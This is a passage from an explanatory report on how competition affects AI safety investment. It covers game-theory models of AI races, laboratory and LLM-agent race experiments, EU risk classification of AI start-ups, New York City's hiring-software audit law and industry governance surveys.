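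These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs in the model choose the assumed speed. The model can show what would follow if real labs raced that hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

It also predicts that more safety work alone would leave a high risk of catastrophe, because the labs would still be racing. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%.

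### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can affect when a firm releases a product as well as how much it spends on safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each have a new AI product and do not know whether it is safe. A firm can release its product at once, which shows everyone whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it is not. Or it can wait one period and run a beta test, which may miss a danger. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later.

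In their model, if the beta test is perfect, early release teaches a firm nothing extra. Suppose two products each have a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a safe product earns $10 million per period while an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million. Immediate release then has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $100 million, a loss of $1 million. If both firms release immediately, they split that loss. Together they would do best by waiting for their tests.

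Suppose the two products have a correlation of 0.5 in their risks, as they might if they used similar technology. The chance that both are safe is then 85.5%. What happens depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

| First mover's market share | Expected gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.43 million | Both wait |
| 60% | $0.86 million | Both wait or both release early, depending on what each expects |
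| 65% | $1.28 million | Both release early |

At 65%, the gain exceeds the full $1 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 60%, the gain exceeds only the half of the loss that each firm bears when both release early, so each firm waits if it trusts its rival to wait and releases early if it does not. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. A difference of ten percentage points in market share is enough to determine whether either firm waits for the test.

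Competition can also lead to too little early release. If beta tests are weak and the two products have similar risks, a firm can learn a great deal by watching its rival's launch, so each would like the other to go first. In a special case with equal profits and liability, Choi and colleagues find that as the probability of danger rises, competition first produces races to the bottom, then too little early release, and finally no distortion, because the risk is so high that nobody releases early anyway.

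In that special case, competition does more damage where risk is lower, because premature release occurs at the lower end of the range. But the range starts at a 50% chance that the product is unsafe, which no regulator would call low risk. "Too little" early release means less than would maximise the two firms' combined profit. If a failure would do enormous harm to society and the two periods count about equally, the best outcome is for neither firm to release early.

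Choi and colleagues would use liability to bring firms' decisions closer to what is good for society. A firm would pay the same share of the damage as it receives of its product's benefits, which may be less than the full damage. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should pay a third of the damage. Liability alone would not stop the race as long as the early firm still took customers from the late one, so they suggest supporting open models to weaken that advantage. They would also give researchers wider access to computing power and data so that AI systems become less alike, because a race to the bottom is more likely when rival products share the same risks. Where these measures are not enough, they see a case for direct regulation such as the EU AI Act.

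### When competition raises safety investment

All these races offer a prize for being first, but many businesses that use AI have no such prize. For example, a shoe shop that adds a chatbot a month before its competitor does not take over the market.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot saves the firms money but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Accidents hurt the firm that uses the chatbot, through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider and the firms can both pay for safety training, which makes accidents rarer. The model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes.

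In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms next decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers, with no advantage for finishing first.

A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs per sale, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. The sales it takes are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The same business-stealing effect made firms hurry in the race models, but here a firm takes business by being safer.

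That does not mean more competitors always lead to safer products. Tsoy's formulas show why if we put in some illustrative numbers. Suppose customers see the competing shops as close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety training halves the accident rate, and the shops do the final training themselves. The safety level of a shop without close competitors is set at 100:

| Market | Safety level each shop chooses | Level that maximises industry profit |
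|---|---|---|
| No close competitors | 100 | 100 |
| Two competing shops | 92 | 71 |
| Five competing shops | 74 | 38 |

In this model, competition makes chatbots safer than they would be under a cartel, but less safe than if one shop had the market to itself. With five shops, each invests almost twice as much as would be best for their combined profit. But each invests 26% less than it would without close competitors, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training, and its chatbot causes about 36% more accidents per use.

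Tsoy's benchmark is also limited because it is the level of safety that maximises industry profit, which may not protect customers well. The paper's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm customers suffer in accidents. When Tsoy adds that harm, the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of the harm. A shop could therefore exceed the profit-maximising level and still do too little to protect customers.

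The provider may invest too little in safety training because its training improves every firm's chatbot, but it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. This can happen even when the firms would pay for more training if they could act together. The provider's incentive to invest grows as it gains customers, and with enough of them it may do so much that the firms stop adding safety training of their own.

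In the model, moving legal responsibility from the shops to the provider does not help by itself, because a provider that must pay for accidents raises its fees and everyone invests as before. Adding liability beyond what the shops already pay increases safety when training can prevent most of the losses. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, but a very strict one may lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of this minimum, which is a strong assumption for products that rarely face an outside check.

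### Why the models disagree

The one-firm formula helps reconcile these results. Testing time depends on the ratio of the cost of a failure to the cost of a week of testing, and competition can raise both. In the first example, a rival made each week four times as expensive, which cut the chatbot's testing from 3.2 weeks to 0.4. But a failure also becomes more expensive if customers who get a wrong answer can switch to the rival. If that cost also rises fourfold, testing stays at 3.2 weeks, and if it rises tenfold, testing increases to 5.1 weeks.

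| Model | Who bears the loss | Advantage of being first | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short race | The unsafe firm | The whole prize | Firms skip safety unless disaster is very likely |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | A very large prize | Firms shift resources from safety to speed |
| Choi and colleagues | The firm up to its liability, then society | A larger market share | Release may come too early, or too few firms may go first |
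| Tsoy | Mainly the firm that uses the model | None | Firms invest more than maximises industry profit, though each may invest less as rivals multiply |

The first assumption behind the disagreement is about who bears the loss. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the losses from their own accidents, so they gain by preventing them. In a race where a catastrophe would harm all the firms, each firm bears its own share of the damage, but much of the risk it adds falls on others.

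A firm also has a reason to invest in safety only if buyers, courts or regulators notice the difference between a safe product and an unsafe one. Tsoy builds this in by making accidents expensive for the firm. If nobody noticed the accidents, the firm would avoid that expense and have no reason to invest. In the model by Han and colleagues, unsafe firms can be caught, but in a short race the penalty is too small to deter them.

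Finally, the models differ in what the first firm wins. If it takes everything, a firm that delays by a week can lose the whole prize, and almost no saving from fewer accidents can make up for that loss. If it gains a few points of market share, the outcome can go either way, as in the example with 55%, 60% and 65%. If it gains nothing, firms can compete on safety.

These conditions do not match the EU's risk tiers. The shop's chatbot is in a low tier, but customers notice many of its mistakes and can buy their shoes elsewhere, so competition may push the shop to fix some of them without regulation. Competition will do less to correct mistakes that customers never discover, such as not being told about a refund they could claim. The ranking tool is in the high-risk tier, but the employers who buy it rarely find out which good applicants it overlooked. A maker that spends ten more weeks on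 fairness pays for all of them and may gain no customers. If employers could compare tools on a standard test, such as one using identical CVs with and without a career gap, a fairer tool could win business, which would give its maker a commercial reason to spend those weeks.

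## What experiments on AI races found

Researchers have also paid volunteers to play through an AI race, because people, unlike the firms in most economic models, do not always choose the option that pays best. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment using the repeated game that Han and colleagues had studied in theory.

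The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

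Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The cost of being unsafe came at the end, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would therefore face a 20% chance of a setback. Tied players each faced their own risk, but a player who lost faced none.

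### What each choice paid

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what players could expect to earn over nine rounds if they never changed their choice. Two safe players each get half the prize plus 9 points, or 59. Two unsafe players each get half the prize plus 18 points, or 68, if they avoid a setback. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets the whole prize plus 21.6 points, again barring a setback, and the safe player gets 5.4. With *p* as the maximum risk, the expected earnings are:

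| Player and rival | Formula | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 68(1 − *p*) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who both choose the faster, unsafe option earn slightly more than two who both choose the safe one. Two safe players earn more only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. Han and colleagues' model similarly has a low-risk band in which enforcing safety makes the racers worse off.

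At 60% and 90%, both players do far better if both are safe. If each had to make one choice for the whole race, a player who abandoned mutual safety would get 48.6 at 60% or 12.2 at 90%, instead of 59. But neither would gain by being the only safe player, so a participant's best choice would depend on what they expected the rival to do.

The real game put safe players at a greater disadvantage because participants could switch between Safe and Unsafe every round. Suppose a rival is always safe, and a player chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds. That player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, because the game gives everything to the leader, however small the lead. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player can expect 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 points instead of 59.

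At 90%, the rules also mean that a player can score more by losing on purpose. If one player is always unsafe and the other is safe in the first round but unsafe in the remaining eight, the second finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. But a real company that had neglected safety would not escape its accidents just because a rival had overtaken it.

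### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. One was that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

The second prediction was that people's general attitude to risk would affect how they played. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

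Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first results differed from their model, because an updated version of the model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more often than in either of the other two groups in simple comparisons of the groups' averages.

The difference is less certain than it appears in those comparisons. In the regressions, which adjust for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, the effects of the 60% and 90% treatments relative to 10% are not statistically significant. The regressions also allow for the two players in a race responding to each other, whereas the simple comparisons treat them as independent. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up about 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

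This is the experiment's closest test of whether people take less care when the risk is lower. Even taken at face value, the effect is small. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% cuts the expected earnings of two players who always choose the unsafe option by more than half, but unsafe choices fell by only eight percentage points.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players copy strategies that earn more. Players can always be safe, always be unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. If players copy success reliably, the simulation predicts almost entirely unsafe play at low risk and almost no unsafe play at 90% risk, but the participants did not play this way.

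The simulation fits the data only if its players hardly respond to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies switches to one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fitted version reproduces the higher rate of unsafe play at 10% and the small difference between 60% and 90%. But a model this noisy is weak support for any particular explanation of people's choices.

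### Copying the rival and falling behind

After the two predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that participants tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In a regression that accounts for the player's own last move and position in the race, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%.

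It is unclear how much of this is a reaction to the rival. Some pairs may have been more unsafe than others throughout, in which case the rival's last move partly reflects the kind of pair it was. The preregistered form of analysis accounts for such differences between pairs. For players who had just been safe themselves, it estimates that the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The estimate was 1.9 in a similar regression that did not account for those differences.

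The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain. When both players have just been safe, each step of lead reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p-value 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. When the player has just been unsafe and the rival safe, a lead is instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

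Any effect of falling behind is hard to estimate, partly because a player's position in the race depends on their earlier choices. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so people who are unsafe by habit are often in the lead, which can hide a real fear of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe these results as associations, not as the effect of one round on the next.

If the copying is real, a company that sees a rival shorten its tests might shorten its own, even if its managers dislike risk. Publishing how much testing each company does could then help, by reassuring careful firms about their rivals, or backfire, by showing them that a rival has cut back. The experiment could not compare these possibilities because every participant saw the rival's last move.

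### Why the experiment cannot isolate competition

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but kept the competition constant. Every participant had exactly one rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show that competition causes people to cut safety. A high rate of unsafe play does not prove it either, because Unsafe paid more per round even when both players chose it, which gave people a reason to choose it even if they cared nothing about winning.

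The AI race experiment had no group without rivals to serve as a baseline. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss used a different laboratory game and found that people took excessive risks even when they were not competing for a prize. Some of the unsafe choices in the AI race may also have had little to do with having a rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han have data only for groups with a rival, so their results can't show whether competition does more damage at low risk. Testing that would require at least four groups, with and without a rival at both low and high risk. Suppose a rival raised the share of unsafe choices from 50% to 64% at low risk and from 35% to 56% at high risk. Low-risk players would be less safe overall, but competition would have added 14 percentage points to their unsafe choices, compared with 21 at high risk.

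The experiment also left out the people whom unsafe AI might hurt, since only the player who suffered a setback lost money. Participants might have been more careful if a setback had also taken money from a stranger, or less careful if only the stranger had lost money. The maker of the ranking tool is closer to the second case, in which someone else bears the loss.

The stakes were small as well. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2 for about 20 minutes. In the 10% group, the gap between everyone playing safe and everyone playing unsafe was 2.2 points, or about 4 pence. People recruited online also decide alone and within two minutes, while a company has lawyers, engineers and investors who may argue about a launch for weeks.

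### The same race with AI agents

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a team that included some of the same researchers repeated the two-player race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in place of people. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human participants.

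The models also responded to risk in different ways. Three Gemini models became safer as the maximum risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, which is close to the strategy that would earn a pair the most. Its choices at 10% would look reckless to anyone who saw the label "Unsafe" but not the payoffs.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two smallest OpenAI models. More competitors had no steady effect:

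| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

These races are a poor test of competition because adding players also changed how many points each choice earned. Under the paper's formulas, when everyone is safe in a round, each player earns 0.33 points with three players, 0 with four, and −0.2 with five. An agent that became less safe in a larger group could have been responding to those scores. The instructions also got longer as the group grew, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

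The models' instructions affected their play much more than the number of rivals did. Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with a particular appetite for risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference. If a company used AI agents to help decide on a launch, a sentence in the instructions could therefore make their advice cautious or reckless.

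Some of the agents may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from the record of play only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven larger or newer models may do much better, but their choices alone are not enough to tell.

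The small model's choices also shifted when only the game's presentation changed. It chose Unsafe 61% of the time when given a card with the consequences of each move already calculated, compared with 52% without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in different settings. The setting affected the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did.

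AI agents are cheap and can play thousands of races, but another drawback of using them in place of people is that copies of one model behave too much alike. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, human participants showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulated industry of copies of one model would miss most of the variety among human decision-makers, including the few careless competitors who might set off a race.

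### Contests that vary the number of rivals

Some older laboratory contests, which did not involve AI, vary competition directly. In the clearest design, taking a risk never helps a player win, so taking more risk when there are more rivals cannot be a sensible strategy.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points at the start of each of 15 rounds. The students could bet any number of them on a lottery with an 80% chance of losing the stake and a 20% chance of getting back four times as much. Whoever had the most points at the end of the round won cash, and the others got nothing.

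The best bet was zero. Against three rivals who all bet, a student who kept all 100 points won if all three lost their lotteries, a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. A student who bet the most won only by winning the lottery, a probability of 20%.

Students nevertheless bet an average of 18 points with one rival and 37 with three. Eriksen and Kvaløy doubled the prize in the larger contest to keep each student's average winnings the same. When they also told students the winner's final point total, the average bet rose to about 50. This information could have helped students learn that betting nothing was best, and some did, but others increased their bets.

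The gap between the groups took time to emerge. In the first round, students with one rival bet 31 points and those with three bet 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the following rounds, students with one rival cut their bets by about half, while those with three bet about as much as before. Competition may therefore have done more to stop students from learning that the risk was pointless than to make them reckless at the start. A software company in a crowded market could similarly keep skipping tests that weren't delaying its launches.

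How a contest rewards success can matter as much as the number of rivals. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018), players chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Ninety-nine boxes held a green chip, which helped the player win. The other held a red chip, which wiped out all the player's green chips and brought a penalty. Opening 40 boxes therefore carried a 40% chance of finding the red chip.

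In one version, the player with the most green chips always won. In the other, green chips worked like raffle tickets, so a player with 40 chips was twice as likely to win as a player with 20. Spadoni and Potters ran both versions with two players and with eight.

| Contest | Measure of risk | Two players | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksen and Kvaløy, no information about the winner | Points bet out of 100 | 18 | 37 (four players) |
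| Spadoni and Potters, most chips wins | Boxes opened out of 100 | 38 | 51 (eight players) |
| Spadoni and Potters, raffle | Boxes opened out of 100 | 36 | 35 (eight players) |

Adding rivals led people to take more risk only when the best performer was sure to win. In the raffle, six extra rivals made no difference, although game theory predicted that they would. The result comes from 178 people, with only six groups of eight in each version, but it fits models in which races become more dangerous when a small lead decides who wins. Companies competing for one exclusive contract would be in a situation like the first version, while shops that each keep a share of the customers would be closer to the raffle.

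Some economic competition has the opposite effect. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Do markets encourage risk-seeking behaviour?*, Mengel and Peeters found that taking part in a market made people less willing to take risks. They attribute this to people comparing their results with those of others. When one person's losses tend to coincide with another's gains, a failed gamble hurts more because it leaves the loser both poorer and further behind.

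## What audits and surveys show about firms that use AI

Companies that sell or use AI have far more at stake than the volunteers in the race experiments, who risked a few pounds each. Researchers have studied these companies by sorting their products into the EU's risk tiers, reading their published audits and asking their employees how they work. Few set out to study competition, but their work shows how freely firms can choose their own level of checking.

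### How many products are high-risk

In 2021 the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Two German studies have since classified real products by risk. The first, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), covered 106 AI systems while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The systems came from a library that grew out of a project with the German economics ministry, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

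The second study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covered 628 German AI start-ups. A language model searched the start-ups' websites and listed 2,451 uses of AI. Five language models then voted on each use's risk tier, and two human reviewers checked the results. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use.

| Study | Sample | High-risk | Lower tiers | Unclear |
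|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 AI systems | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | 628 start-ups | 23% | 66% | 11% |

The institute leaves out the 69 unclear start-ups when it reports its results. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% had no duties tied to their tier. If every unclear case were high-risk, 34% of all the start-ups would be high-risk. The same assumption gives 58% in the 2023 study.

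The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups, but the two figures may be compatible. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies, which had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one.

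The institute's figure may also be too high because the institute ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks and finished its work before the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component.

The language models put 197 start-ups in the high-risk tier, or 35% of those classified. Human reviewers then moved 55 of them down and moved none up. These reviewers had no product to sell, but a company that does could make the same downward move in a doubtful case. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had reasoned well or just wanted to avoid the work that the high-risk tier requires.

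Many cases were unclear because the tier depended on details the websites left out. Software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

### What a firm gains from a lower tier

A 2021 study for the Commission, quoted by appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply. The median start-up in the institute's sample had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its tier. Compliance could therefore use 9% to 22% of the money such a company had raised. The estimate predates the final law, which simplified some duties for small firms, so the real cost may be lower.

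Even the lower estimate is about seven times the €30,000 that a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined. Claiming a lower tier saves a firm the cost of compliance even if it has no competitors. Competition adds to the temptation, because a rival that claims a lower tier can charge less and launch sooner. A maker of ranking tools that classifies its product correctly may lose customers to one that claims a lower tier.

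Honest firms can also assign an AI system to the wrong tier. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems with an online tool. The employees answered questions such as whether the law applied, whether the system counted as AI, and whether its purpose was on one of the law's lists. Eleven classified their own projects while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone while the tool recorded how long they took and what help they used.

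The employees struggled with legal definitions and the scope of the law, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. A small software company may find classification harder, since it has fewer experts to ask. The study focused on what made classification difficult, so it is little help in judging whether firms' mistakes tend to favour the lower tier.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated software that scores or ranks job applicants, but it lets firms decide whether it applies to them. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

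The law covers the software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, because one gives the most weight to the score and the other gives more weight to interviews. Each employer judges for itself whether its use meets these conditions, and applicants cannot see how it reached that judgement.

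Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well this worked a few months after the law took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to search for the required documents as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

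These numbers look terrible, but they do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a notice on its website may:

- use no such software;
- use it in a way that the law does not cover;
- send the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows;
- have put the notice somewhere that the students did not find;
- be breaking the law, perhaps without having heard of it.

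Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit report is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The share of covered employers that published a report could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published one. The range cannot be narrowed because nobody outside the firms knows how many use the software in a way the law covers.

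The researchers also contacted the employers, with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York to comply. The 23 may all have been right, but the law gave job applicants no formal way to challenge that claim.

### What the published audits contain

The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

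Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have published only the good results. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool.

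Employers had a legal reason to keep a bad audit private. An applicant's lawyer could use a published audit as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the penalty for breaking the city's law. That penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. Employers would have the same reason to withhold audits even if they had no competitors, so the missing audits are weak evidence about AI races.

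In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits published up to November 2024. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier finding of fewer problems, because one audit can report dozens of ratios.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being compared. If these applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

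The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these audits, the auditor gave made-up applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair. An employer that published one could say it had carried out the check, even though it had learned nothing about its software.

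Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires employers to have an audit every year. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the software or posted a new report where the researchers did not find it.

### What happened when an authority looked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who does not know that software ranked them has little reason to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

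In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

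The staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline about hiring software. Three-quarters of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

Publishing a document does little good unless somebody competent reads it. All 32 companies had posted audits, and nearly all of them looked compliant in a superficial review. A company under pressure to save time would have risked little by doing the audit badly.

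The EU has avoided part of New York's problem, because researchers will be able to count the claims to the Article 6(3) exemption in the EU database. But a provider that thinks its product is not on the high-risk list at all does not register it, so outsiders looking for such products will be in much the same position as the Cornell students.

### What employees say about time pressure

The best academic survey on this subject asked the people who often decide what a product team works on. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain, and interviewed 25 American product managers. They recruited the survey participants through Prolific, the same website that supplied volunteers for the AI race experiment. The survey participants ticked every step they had taken to use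 generative AI responsibly:

| Step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 46.9% |
| Testing for unfairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

The survey included people who only used generative AI in their daily work, and nearly a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing. Some respondents had no AI product to test, and others may have had colleagues who did the testing. These figures therefore do not mean that companies release 70% of their products without a bias test.

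When asked about obstacles, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use meant, 46% lacked resources or tools, and 37% lacked incentives. Time pressure was not among the listed obstacles, but it came up in the interviews. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager rewarded this way has a reason to skip a slow test even if the company has no close rival.

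The product managers interviewed most often took steps that needed few resources and did not delay the product, such as reviewing a model's answers or keeping private data out of it. Audits and bias tests needed more people and support from senior managers. A company in a hurry might therefore cut its slowest checks first, whatever the product's risk tier.

In a regression that adjusted for industry and company size, people whose employer had a generative AI policy had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. If 3% of people without such a policy did this testing, that would correspond to about 31% of people with one. But the same people reported both the policy and the testing. As with the NIST framework, companies that were already careful may also have been more likely to adopt a policy.

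In Gradient Flow's industry survey, *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 45% of respondents named pressure to ship quickly as the main barrier to AI governance. The share was 56% among technical leaders, according to National Law Review's *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

Many people name speed as a barrier, which shows that they feel hurried but not that competitors are the reason. A manager may want to release a chatbot by Friday because a rival is about to launch, because the budget runs out or because the chief executive has promised it to investors. These answers also don't show how many tests a company skipped, since an employee who finds the pace stressful may still complete every test.

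The same survey found that 48% of organisations monitored their AI systems for accuracy, misuse or declining performance, but the share was much lower among small firms. Small firms may be less careful, but they may also have less to monitor. Only 30% of the organisations had deployed a generative AI system, and large companies were about five times as likely as small ones to have deployed several. A fair comparison would include only firms with similar AI systems in use.

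One survey comes closer to measuring pressure from rivals. Shadow AI Watch (2026), an anonymous website, describes research by the security vendor TrendAI in which one in seven people called their concerns about an AI deployment "extreme" but approved it anyway, to keep pace with competitors or internal demand. TrendAI has an interest in alarming results because it sells security products. The figure also combines competition with internal demand, so it doesn't show how many people were responding to a rival.

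Other business surveys provide even less evidence about testing. Thomson Reuters reports, from an analysis of 1,000 companies, that 38% of those in the United States had published AI policies, but a company can publish a policy without testing its AI. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports a finding by the consultancy Grant Thornton that 78% of American executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Those executives may have done too little checking, or they may know more about what an audit involves than the other 22%.

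### Whether lower-risk products get fewer checks

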